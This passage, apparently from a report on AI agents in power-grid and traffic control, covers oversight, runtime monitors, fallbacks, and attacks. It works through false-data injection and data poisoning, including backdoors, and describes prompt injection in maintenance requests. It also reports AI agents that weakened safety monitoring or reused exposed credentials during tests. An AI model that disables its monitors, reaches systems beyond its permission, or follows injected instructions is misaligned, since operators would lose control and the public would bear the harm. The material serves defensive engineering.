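A car that asks for help one hour into the power cut has 200 requests ahead of it and waits two hours. If the surge stops after two hours, the operators need another four hours to clear the remaining 400 requests. Doubling the staff to ten would only halve the rate at which the queue grows. Keeping up would take 15 people, three times as many as on a normal day.

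These requests have a common cause, though, so an operator could answer many of them at once by confirming that the signals in a whole district are out. Waymo similarly began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This leaves more of the decision to software, which then depends on accurate information about the power cut.

Answering faster would not have solved everything. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. Remote staff who handle each car as a separate case may not see which cars those are. Grid operators would face the same difficulty if a storm made agents at 20 substations call for help at the same time.

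### What an escalation should contain

In the hypothetical evening peak, the N-1 simulation showed at 17:50 that losing one line would overload the line beside it. An agent could report this as follows (the names and figures are invented).

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What | If the Northgate–Hill line fails, the Northgate–Park line will carry 110 per cent of its limit. Nothing is overloaded now. |
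| Where | North of the city, at Northgate substation |
| Why an operator is needed | Both of the lasting remedies require approval |
| Time left | Answer by 19:10. The remedy must be in place by 19:20 and takes up to ten minutes. |
| Options simulated | Redispatch of 60 MW: 94 per cent, costs €6,000. Splitting the substation: 85 per cent, no fuel cost, but one district would depend on a single line. |
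| Default if nobody answers | At 19:10, discharge the city's battery at 40 MW: 99 per cent, for up to two hours |

The message names the substation, which ACAT's recommendations did not do. It also gives a drawback for each remedy, so the operator can weigh them. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which explanations made some teams defer blindly to an AI, so predicted flows that an operator can check are probably more useful than a paragraph arguing for one option. The agent should also report anything it has already done to hide the problem, such as using half of the battery's charge.

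How much detail an operator can use depends on the time left to act. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos asked operators to think aloud as they worked. When a line has just failed, operators need one plan they can carry out quickly. For problems expected later the same day, they prefer a staged set of plans, so that they can do more if the congestion gets worse. For problems expected the next day, they first want to know how the problem differs between weather forecasts. The team's proposed design lets operators respond, for example by asking for a plan that covers only one region and takes less than five minutes to calculate.

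Operators also need a quick way to test an option. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that produces suggestions in under three seconds. The operator tries them in a simulation and confirms one before the software carries it out.

### Tools for sorting alarms

Alarm triage means sorting alarms by urgency and grouping those with the same cause. Much of this requires only simple rules. Emerson's table suggests giving about 80 per cent of alarms low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. Software can also fill in facts that operators would otherwise have to look up. In 2003 MISO's operators missed alarms about FirstEnergy's circuit breakers. The alarms named only the breaker, and finding the line it belonged to took a separate search.

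Newer tools are designed to explain what happened. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes DrAgent, which analyses recordings of grid disturbances and shows its diagnosis step by step so that operators can inspect it. AI4REALNET (2026) includes an alarm function in its planned assistant for operators, and EPRI has presented a language-model assistant for alarms. These are early efforts, and in 2025 *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* described AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy".

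A triage tool can also hide an important alarm, so operators should be able to open the full list at any time, and the tool should not be able to silence high-priority alarms. A network company can test the tool by replaying alarms from past disturbances and counting how many important ones it would have hidden.

### Staffing, training and manual practice

The San Francisco example shows why a company can't set staff numbers from the average workload. But if it kept 15 people on shift for work that five can do, most would have little to do. *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), warns against giving operators too much or too little work, and recommends that they always have something to think about without having to multitask. The company could give the extra people other work nearby, such as planning the next day's maintenance, and call them in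 when a backlog starts to form. They would need regular practice to be of any use.

Procedures can't replace practice. *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* (2025) describes operators in motorway radio rooms who train with long manuals that often don't fit real incidents. During long, tiring shifts, they must weigh traffic and weather while coordinating police, ambulances and maintenance crews. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. She recommended teaching general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

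To maintain manual skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where this is impossible. A grid operator can't take over from a protection relay, but could work out a remedy for congestion before seeing the agent's proposals. This takes longer but gives an independent check on the agent. Bainbridge warned against making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Trainers should therefore plant bad advice in the simulator, not in live operation.

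The need for practice will probably grow. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes operators who mostly searched for solutions by hand and then checked them in a simulation. Operators who learned that way can draw on the experience when an agent fails, but their successors may never gain it. Picault and Goubet suggest that language-model agents could help trainees explore how a grid behaves, since experienced operators have little time to teach them. This would help only if the trainees still chose what to simulate themselves.

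### Whether human oversight adds safety

The main argument for keeping an operator in charge is that operators have information the software lacks. In 2003 the most useful warnings reached FirstEnergy by telephone, and no program in its control room had access to those calls. The participant noticed that ACAT's remedies departed from operating practice. A person can also recognise a situation that the designers did not plan for.

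The same blackout is also evidence for the other side, because the operators received those calls but believed their screens. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) summarises research in which decision-support software weakened people's judgement even though they kept formal authority to decide. Bainbridge went further and called the human monitor's job "an impossible task". If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

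Whether human review helps in a given control room depends on how many bad proposals the operators catch and how many good ones they reject. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad. If operators catch half of the bad ones and wrongly reject 3 per cent of the good ones, they prevent 10 mistakes and turn down about 29 good proposals. If each mistake would have cost €500,000 and each needless rejection costs €5,000, the review saves €5 million and loses about €150,000, before counting the operators' time. If the operators approve everything, the review saves nothing, even though a person has signed off on every decision.

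A network company therefore needs to measure how often its operators catch the agent's errors, whether or not the law requires human oversight. Approval records alone cannot show this, because operators who accept 99 per cent of proposals may have an excellent agent or may have stopped checking. Simulator sessions with planted errors can distinguish the two, provided the operators are as busy as they would be on a difficult evening shift.

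## Containing a failed or mistaken agent

Even alert operators will miss some of an agent's mistakes, and other mistakes cause damage before anyone can react. Engineers therefore surround the agent with layers of protection that work without an operator. The inner layers limit or check what the agent proposes, and the outer layers are physical devices that the agent cannot switch off.

### Training the agent to respect limits

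Safe reinforcement learning builds the limits into training. A common method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for each violation. The training program raises the penalty while violations exceed a permitted rate and lowers it once they fall below it.

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated 118-bus grid. Every half hour, the agent decided which of 54 generators to run and at what output. The stress tests cut every line's limit to 85 per cent of its normal value or raised demand by 15 per cent.

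| | Trained on cost alone | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost per day | £1.58 million | £3.50 million |
| Reserve shortfalls | 7% | 0% |
| Line overloads, normal conditions | 36% | 6% |
| Line overloads, lower line limits | 49% | 16% |
| Line overloads, higher demand | 41% | 9% |

The penalties removed the reserve shortfalls and most of the overloads, but the daily cost more than doubled. This increase overstates the cost of safety, because no network company could run a grid on the cheaper plan. A simple rule that started the cheapest plants first and ignored line limits cost £2.89 million a day, and keeping every generator on cost £4.34 million. The comparison would be more informative if it included a conventional optimiser that respected the line limits.

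The remaining overloads are a bigger problem than the cost. Penalties of this kind control the total number of violations over a run, but a real grid has to stay within its limits at every moment. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of benchmark tasks for grid agents, acknowledges this compromise. It counts lost customers and split grids over a whole run because popular training methods need the limits in that form. Safe training leads to fewer bad proposals, but other layers have to catch the rest.

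### Caps and simulation

The simplest of those layers is a cap on how much the agent can change and how fast. Suppose an agent may shift at most 20 MW between power plants every five minutes. If a software fault reverses its decisions and an operator notices after 15 minutes, the operator has to undo at most 60 MW instead of several hundred. The cap should also limit the total change over an hour, because small permitted steps can add up to a large mistake.

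Caps on an agent's actions also slow down good responses. They offer little protection when the agent changes the grid's topology, since opening a single line can overload another. Engineers can limit the number of switching actions per hour and list the lines the agent may open, but they still need to check each action's effect.

Software can catch an unsafe action by simulating it before sending it to the grid. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, describes a "safety shield" that predicts every line's loading one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98 per cent of its limit, the shield discards the action and does nothing instead. On a 14-bus grid with a line forced out of service, an agent without the shield kept the grid running for an average of 50 steps out of 200, compared with 158 with the shield.

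The highest loading in the shielded runs still averaged 114 per cent, well above the shield's threshold. This is probably because a grid that has just lost a line can overload even if the agent does nothing, so vetoing an action helps only if the replacement is safer. The evidence is also weak, since each method was tested in only 20 runs. On a larger grid, the agent completed every run without a shield.

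A shield also misses any danger that its grid model leaves out. A gap in a grid model hid the danger before the June 2024 blackout in south-east Europe.

### A runtime monitor for a heating line

A runtime monitor is a separate, simple check that can block or replace an agent's action. One widely studied rule for such a monitor is the control-barrier condition. It uses a safety margin h, which is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a version for decisions at fixed intervals:

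h(next step) ≥ (1 − η) × h(now)

The constant η lies between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1, each step may use at most a tenth of the remaining margin, so a positive margin can never become negative. The monitor allows any action that meets the condition and replaces any other action with the closest one that does.

An overhead line is a good example because it heats slowly. *Integrating Conductor Health into Dynamic Line Rating and Unit Commitment* (2025) uses a temperature limit of 95°C and notes that a line gets 95 per cent of the way to its final temperature in about 42 minutes. This means the line closes about a fifteenth of the remaining gap each minute. *Unlocking Transmission Flexibility under Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which some lines heat as much as four times more slowly.

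Suppose that on a given day the line would settle at

35°C + 60°C × (current ÷ current limit)²

so that it reaches exactly 95°C at its current limit. The margin h is 95°C minus the line's present temperature. With η = 0.1, the monitor allows the following.

| Line temperature | Margin | Largest rise in the next minute | Highest current, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65°C | 30°C | 3°C | 112% |
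| 75°C | 20°C | 2°C | 108% |
| 85°C | 10°C | 1°C | 104% |
| 95°C | 0°C | 0°C | 100% |

If the agent proposed raising the current to 120 per cent when the line was at 75°C, the line would warm by 3.1°C in the next minute. That is more than the condition allows, so the monitor would reduce the current to 108 per cent. A cool line can carry extra power for a while, but the allowance shrinks to zero as the line warms. If η were one fifteenth, the condition would never allow more than 100 per cent, the ordinary fixed limit.

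The monitor's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Wind has the strongest influence on how much current a power line can carry, so the monitor needs live weather data or a cautious assumption about the wind. Learned models weaken the guarantee further. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) withdrew its earlier claim of zero violations in a simple balancing task after an audit found violations on about 14 per cent of steps. The safety margin was based on data from one version of the agent, and further training took the agent into situations where that margin was wrong.

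There must also be an available action that satisfies the condition. If a neighbouring line fails and the current jumps to 120 per cent, the monitor has to bring it down within a minute, which is faster than many power plants can respond.

### The simplex architecture

The simplex architecture consists of a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers trust, and a switch between them. Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that is proven correct. A checker tests whether the fast program's list is in order, and a timer limits how long the program can take. If the list is wrong or late, the slow program sorts it, so the final result is always correct.

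Checking that a control command is correct is harder than checking that a list is sorted. Sha's solution is to accept any command that leaves the system in a state that a simple back-up controller can still handle. The Boeing 777, for example, has elaborate flight-control software and a simpler back-up derived from the 747's. The elaborate software should keep the aircraft in conditions the back-up can handle.

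The switch therefore has to happen while the fallback can still recover. Suppose the fallback for the heating line is a preset redispatch that takes five minutes to reduce the flow. The neighbouring line fails, the current jumps to 120 per cent, and the agent does nothing useful. If the switch happens at 84°C, the line peaks just below 95°C. Switching at 90°C is too late, because the line will reach about 99°C before the redispatch takes effect.

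This restricts the agent even when nothing has gone wrong. A line running steadily at 90 per cent of its current limit is already at about 84°C, so the agent has to stay below 90 per cent in case the neighbouring line fails. With a faster fallback, such as a battery that responded within a minute, the agent could use about 98 per cent.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses the same restriction for mobile robots. Its system has several fallbacks and determines during operation which ones could recover from the current state. This gives the complex controller more freedom to act than a single fallback would.

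Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied the architecture to the voltage of a solar inverter in a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with its own generators. The switch activates the fallback controller if the proposed action could make the voltage unsafe during the next step or leave the system unrecoverable at the end of it. The team tested this with a controller designed to keep raising the voltage. On average, the system switched to the fallback at 492.1 volts, just below the limit of 494.4 volts and about three steps (9 milliseconds) before a violation.

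In normal operation, the neural controller brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the fallback. The architecture thus kept the neural controller's speed without requiring trust in it. Control returns to the neural controller only when the margin is large enough to last for several steps, which prevents rapid switching.

Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the fallback. FirstEnergy's backup server lacked this protection in 2003 because it took over the stalled alarm program.

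### When the sensors are wrong

Monitors and fallbacks also depend on measurements. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, tested a way to repair bad sensor data before it reaches a traffic signal controller. A separate detector first has to flag the readings as suspect. A neural network trained on traffic from several cities then reconstructs the likely queues from the remaining readings and recent history. The method does not change the signal controller.

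The team simulated traffic based on data from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. When readings were false, MDRC reduced average travel time by 6.8 per cent. When sensors failed, travel times were 12.8 per cent lower than with RobustLight, an earlier recovery method. The table shows average travel times in seconds under a fixed timetable and under max-pressure control, with half of the sensors missing.

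| Traffic data | Fixed timetable | Max-pressure alone | Max-pressure with MDRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 1,060 | 432 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 1,210 | 912 |
| Jinan 3 | 383 | 1,110 | 371 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 1,187 | 440 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 783 | 350 |

MDRC prevented most of the damage in four of the five cases. But a fixed timetable, which needs no sensors, did better in two of them. Across all three controllers that Li and colleagues tested in these cities, the timetable did better in 6 of 15 cases with half the sensors missing and in none with a quarter missing. A city could therefore repair the data when a few sensors fail and switch to a timetable when many do.

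The team also connected roadside radars, a server and a commercial signal controller at a real junction for 9.16 hours. The system delivered a decision in 99.79 per cent of the one-second cycles and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. The commercial controller still enforced the permitted phases and timings. The total processing time of about 38 milliseconds combines separate measurements of the recovery network and the rest of the system, so the run mainly shows that the connections work.

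None of the simulations included a detector that missed bad data or raised false alarms. Repaired data can look normal, so the system should label it. Otherwise a check for missing measurements would no longer alert an operator.

### Protection that no agent can override

The last safeguard in a traffic signal cabinet is the conflict monitor. It measures the voltage on the circuits that feed the lamps and compares the lit signals with a stored list of permitted combinations. If two conflicting directions both have a green light, it disconnects the controller's outputs and makes the whole junction flash. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* says that every direction should then flash red.

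The monitor works with any controller because it checks the lamps' power supply rather than the software's commands. Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* notes that strong winds or a collision can turn a signal head so that its green light faces the wrong road, and the monitor cannot detect this. It also would not stop an agent from keeping a side street on red for ten minutes.

The grid's last layer includes the protection relays on its lines. If frequency falls too far, other relays in local networks each disconnect a block of customers at a preset frequency, without a message from the control room. This is called under-frequency load shedding. In Great Britain, the first stage operates at 48.8 hertz and should cut about 5 per cent of demand. If frequency keeps falling, further stages cut more.

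Islanding, or running part of the network separately, can also keep power on in some areas. The island's own generators must maintain its frequency and voltage. If a district with 300 MW of generation and 360 MW of demand separates from the grid, it has to shed 60 MW of demand or find another source almost at once. An agent that prepares for islanding should therefore keep local generation and demand closely matched before the split.

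Accidental islands are dangerous because a small generator might keep a line live after the main supply has gone. Many small generators therefore have loss-of-mains protection, which disconnects them if frequency changes quickly or the voltage waveform suddenly shifts. Both can also happen during a disturbance while the generator is still connected to the main grid.

### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

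At 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and relays cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, describes the outage that followed.

The voltage disturbance triggered loss-of-mains protection on small generators producing about 150 MW. The Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm became unstable and lost 737 MW, and a 244 MW steam turbine at Little Barford power station shut down. Within about a second, the grid had lost more than 1,130 MW. Frequency then fell quickly enough to trigger loss-of-mains protection on another 350 to 430 MW of small generators, although they were still connected to the main grid. The total loss reached about 1,500 MW, but the system operator had reserves to cover only 1,000 MW.

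Those reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 hertz, and frequency began to recover. About a minute after the lightning, a gas turbine at Little Barford also shut down, removing another 210 MW. As frequency fell below 49 hertz, more small generators disconnected. At 48.8 hertz, load shedding cut off 892 MW and 1.15 million customers. Frequency rose above 48.8 hertz within 0.2 seconds and returned to 50 hertz within five minutes. All customers had power again within 45 minutes.

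The load shedding contained the failure, but it relieved the grid by less than planned. The relays cut off 892 MW of demand, yet demand on the transmission grid fell by only 350 MW. An agent that expected the full 892 MW of relief would have been badly wrong. Ofgem infers that the grid also lost about 550 MW of local generation at that point. The relays also disconnected some companies that were supplying reserve power.

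Rail disruption lasted much longer. Built-in protection shut down 29 trains when frequency fell below 49 hertz, although the tracks still had power. Drivers could restart some of them, but 22 locked and needed a technician. The stranded trains blocked lines into two London stations, and train companies cancelled 371 services completely and 220 in part across the network.

The railway's standard set a lower operating limit of 47 hertz, but required normal operation only between 49 and 51. The trains' designers evidently took this to allow disconnection below 49 hertz. As a result, any fall deep enough to trigger load shedding at 48.8 hertz would already have stopped the trains. Someone had to compare the thresholds to find the problem, since load shedding worked and the trains' protection apparently followed its settings, so testing either system alone might not have revealed it. Ofgem's report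 recommends a review of the load-shedding arrangements and mentions a software update that lets the trains restart automatically.

### When falling back is dangerous

A fallback has to take over the network as the agent left it. The agent may have emptied a battery that the fallback relies on, or rearranged substations so that a stored remedy no longer works. It may also stop halfway through a combination of switching actions, the danger NESO warned about. Every plan with several steps therefore needs a rule for whether the fallback should finish or undo it.

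Fallbacks can also cause trouble when many trigger at once. Suppose a faulty update stops the agents controlling 1,000 batteries, each supplying 0.5 MW. If every battery drops to zero output at the same time, the grid loses 500 MW. It would be safer for each battery to hold its last output and reduce it gradually after a random delay, as long as it has enough charge.

If a traffic agent fails but the signal equipment still works, the signal controllers should return to a stored timetable, so that a citywide software failure doesn't set every traffic light flashing at rush hour. They can reserve flashing lights for faults in the equipment itself.

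A fallback that nobody has used for years may not work. Network companies can test it by switching to it on quiet nights and checking that it takes over properly, including after the agent has changed the network. Standard tests exist for some simple devices. For example, Washington State's transport department (WSDOT) has a test method for the conflict monitor supplied with each signal cabinet.

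### If the operator does not answer

In the earlier example of an escalation message, the agent discharges the city's battery at 19:10 if nobody has approved a lasting remedy. The battery can run for two hours, so this default only postpones the decision. A replacement takes up to ten minutes, so it has to start by 21:00 unless demand has fallen enough by then.

The agent should use that time to check that its message arrived and to try to reach someone else, such as a supervisor or a second control room. Meanwhile it should stop any optional actions, such as switching to save money, and keep the battery's remaining charge visible on the operators' screens.

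The harder decision is whether an agent may take an action that normally needs approval if operators don't respond. If silence counts as approval, agents would have the most freedom when the control room is overloaded and operators know least about the grid. But if an agent can never take such an action without approval, it may have to leave a preventable overload to the relays. A network company can settle this in advance by approving a few specific remedies for use after a deadline. In the example, it might allow the 60 MW redispatch at 21:00 if a new simulation confirms that it still works, but not the riskier substation split.

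*Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes a similar order of fallbacks for grids: cautious redispatch first, then automatic protection, and controlled load shedding as a last resort. Each later step harms more people, so the timer should leave enough time for redispatch to take effect before the relays have to act.

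## Attacks on the agents and their data

An attacker can study each layer of protection and look for a way around it, whereas a random fault gets past several layers only by chance. An agent also gives an attacker more places to start than a protection relay, which measures the current on its own line and depends on little else. An agent that runs a region relies on thousands of remote meters, outside weather forecasts, and network links that carry its commands and software updates. It may also contain a model trained on stored data, and if it uses a language model, it reads text written by strangers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it almost certain that building AI into critical infrastructure gives attackers more to exploit.

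### False measurements that fit the equations

Control rooms do not rely on raw meter readings alone. A program called a state estimator finds the state of the grid that best fits all the readings, then checks how good the fit is. Under the DC approximation, the readings z depend on the state x through

z = Hx + e

where the matrix H describes the lines and their connections, and e is ordinary meter error. The estimator picks the state x̂ that makes the differences between z and Hx̂, called residuals, as small as possible. If some residuals are still too large for meter error to explain, at least one reading is probably wrong.

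Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this check misses a whole class of false readings. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the state, the best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residuals are the same as before, so the false readings raise no alarm.

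In the three-bus network described earlier, a wind farm at A and a gas plant at B supply a city at C. The A–B line carries 80 MW, above its 60 MW limit. Suppose the network has six equally accurate meters.

| Meter | True value | One false reading | Consistent false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm at A | 300 MW | 300 MW | 270 MW |
| Gas plant at B | 60 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW |
| City at C | 360 MW | 360 MW | 360 MW |
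| A to B | 80 MW | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| A to C | 220 MW | 220 MW | 210 MW |
| B to C | 140 MW | 140 MW | 150 MW |
| Largest residual | 0 MW | 17 MW | 0 MW |

When only the A–B reading is false, the best fit gives that line a flow of about 77 MW, which differs from its meter reading by 17 MW. In the last column, all the readings agree, because the grid would have these flows if the gas plant produced 30 MW more and the wind farm 30 MW less. An agent that received these readings would find the line exactly at its limit and take no action. A safety shield or an N-1 simulation based on the same estimate would make the same mistake.

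The attack requires a lot of knowledge and access. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the grid's current configuration and can alter readings from meters in physically protected places such as substations. In the example, the attacker has to change five of the six readings. If an operator or agent has just switched a line, false readings based on the old configuration will usually not fit the new one. The proof also uses the DC approximation, and an attacker needs to know more about the grid's present state if the estimator uses the full AC equations.

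Operators can prevent this attack by protecting enough meters. In the example, the outputs at A and B determine every flow, so if an attacker cannot alter those two readings, any false reading elsewhere will be inconsistent with them. If only the meter at A were protected, the attacker could still invent extra output at B and extra demand in the city. A full grid needs one well-placed protected meter for every bus except the reference bus, which can mean thousands of meters.

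Independent measurements also help if they reach the control room by a different route. The gas plant's billing meter, for example, would still show 60 MW. Physical plausibility checks compare the readings with facts outside the equations, such as the plant's schedule or the wind speed at the wind farm. An attacker can avoid these checks by keeping the false readings within normal forecast errors, so the checks limit the size of the deception but don't prevent it. Software that repairs bad sensor data can't correct false readings that every check has missed.

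### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't alter live readings may be able to alter the stored readings that a model learns from. Changing a model's training data so that it makes mistakes later is called data poisoning.

An attacker can make a conformal prediction range (described in the section on forecasting) too narrow by editing relatively few past records. With 99 past evenings, the 90th smallest forecast error sets the width of a 90 per cent range. If the attacker edits the recorded demand on the 20 evenings with the largest errors to match the forecasts, those errors become zero. The 90th smallest error is then the one that used to be 70th, so the range will contain only about 70 per cent of outcomes, and an agent using it would hold too little reserve. Checking the range against the edited records would not reveal the problem, but checking it against a month of new evenings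 probably would, because about nine outcomes would fall outside the range instead of three.

Poisoning can also plant a backdoor. The model works normally until a rare pattern appears in its inputs, such as a particular combination of readings, and then takes a harmful action. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the pattern. A company that downloads a pretrained model is more at risk because it usually knows little about the training data.

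Network companies can keep signed copies of their training data, limit the influence of any single source, and compare each retrained model with the previous version on protected test data. The US Department of Energy describes a testbed, Mjölnir, where grid companies and suppliers can attack energy-sector AI models and measure how vulnerable each is to manipulation. These methods can't prove that a model has no backdoor, so the caps and physical safeguards around the agent have to work whatever the model has learned.

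### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Anyone who writes text that an agent will read can therefore include instructions for it, which is called prompt injection. For example, someone could add a comment to a maintenance request reviewed by the Californian agents, instructing them to rate the outage as harmless, and a badly designed agent might do so. Manuals, emails, websites and messages from other agents could also contain such instructions.

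Filters can catch some hidden instructions, but attackers can reword the instructions to get past them. A stronger defence limits what a hidden instruction can do if it gets through. A language model with no access to tools could read each request and fill in fixed fields for the line and the start and end times. Ordinary software would reject any line that doesn't exist and run the N-1 study on every request, regardless of the model's output. A hidden instruction could still make the model enter the wrong line, so the human reviewer should see the original text next to the extracted fields.

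### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell with snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, every affected site had a combined firewall and remote-access device that accepted logins from the internet with only a password. Many of the controllers behind these devices still had their default passwords.

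The attackers, who had automated at least part of the work, disabled the controllers that connect each farm to its network company. The companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped.

The attackers also tried to wipe the computers of a heat-and-power plant that serves almost half a million customers. Security software blocked the attempt, but signs of an intruder had appeared months earlier.

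They did more damage at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a wind farm. The farm's mobile router was connected to a private network that the local network company used to communicate with its sites. Any device on that network could contact any other, including a controller at the plant that still had its default password. The attackers explored the plant's systems for a week, then stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Operators restored both before any customer lost heat or electricity. The plant's owner at first assumed that contractors working there that day had caused the shutdown.

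CERT Polska linked the attacks to a group connected with Russia's security service, the FSB. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them to a different group.

Spreading control over many small sites protects a grid against the failure of any one of them. But when the sites use the same equipment, settings and perhaps passwords, breaking into thirty may take little more effort than breaking into one. If each site produced 20 MW, an attacker who stopped 150 of them would remove 3,000 MW, the most that the continental grid's reserves could cover in the German solar case. If one agent controlled all 150 sites, the attacker would need to break into only one system.

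Losing contact with farms that are still generating can also mislead an agent. If it assumed that 30 such farms of 20 MW each had stopped, it would order 600 MW of power that the grid did not need. Its input should therefore distinguish a missing reading from a reading of zero.

### Traffic signals with default passwords

In 2014 Branden Ghena and colleagues at the University of Michigan found similar weaknesses in traffic signals. With a road agency's permission, they showed that they could change its lights on command. The radio links between junctions were unencrypted, and the equipment used default passwords. Conflict monitors still prevented conflicting greens, but an attacker could trigger the monitors on purpose and leave junctions flashing red until a technician arrived.

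Most of these weaknesses came from how the agency set up its equipment, so no single software update could fix them everywhere. A city's exposure today depends on whether it has changed its passwords and encrypted its links. Signal controllers often stay in service for many years, and RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's assessment that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale.

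### What AI adds to an attacker's means

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a report on its hardest test of AI hacking so far. Three OpenAI models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Each model had to gain administrator control of the research division's computers without human help.

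GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April a model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

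The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave them more initial access than intended. The network also imitated a research company rather than a control room, so the result doesn't show that the models could operate grid equipment.

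Active defenders can make a large difference. In an exercise by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, testers got into the networks of a water organisation and a government organisation. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the water organisation quickly detected and isolated the testers, while the government organisation failed to act on its alerts.

The NCSC reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Basic precautions would therefore have stopped many of them. A forgotten controller with a default password used to have some protection because searching for it took skilled people's time, but it loses that protection if software can do the search for a few hundred dollars.

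### The agent's own credentials

An agent should have its own account on the network. If it uses an operator's account, the logs can't show whether the agent or the operator disconnected a power line, and blocking the agent also locks out the operator. The account should follow the principle of least privilege, allowing only what the agent's task requires. The table gives some examples.

| Agent | May read | May send | Must not be able to change |
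|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | Meter and weather data | Forecasts | Any equipment, or the stored meter records |
| Outage-request reader | The text of requests | Fixed fields | Approvals |
| Redispatch agent | The estimated grid state and forecasts | Changes of up to 20 MW every five minutes | Protection settings, or its own cap |
| Signal-timing agent | Detector data | A requested phase | Yellow and all-red times |

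Agents may also use credentials that nobody meant to give them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Network companies should therefore keep passwords out of any file an agent can read, and issue access that expires quickly.

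Network separation limits the damage an attacker can do after taking over the agent. A data diode is a link whose hardware carries data in only one direction. An agent in advisory mode can run outside the control network, receive a copy of the measurements through a diode and show its proposals on a separate screen. An attacker who controlled the agent could then give operators bad advice but could not send commands through that link. One-way links also stop suppliers from logging in remotely to repair equipment, so a technician has to visit the site.

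An agent in autonomous mode needs a path for sending commands to the equipment. Engineers can restrict that path to a few fixed messages, such as a request to raise one power plant's output by 15 MW, and have the runtime monitor check each one. Polish network companies similarly required their communication with each farm's controller to pass through a simple serial link, which made it harder to attack the companies' systems from a farm. But they had set no rules for the administration page of the mobile router beside it, and the attackers used that router to reach the heat-and-power plant.

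CERT Polska recommends preventing devices on such private networks from contacting each other unless they need to. If a company can't verify a private network's security, it should trust that network no more than the internet. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in, and to connect as few systems as possible to the internet, especially operational technology.

### Keeping monitors out of the agent's reach

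In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission to do so. If an engineer asked a grid agent to speed up a slow server, the agent could make a similar mistake by shutting down the runtime monitor. An attacker who took over the agent could shut down the monitor deliberately.

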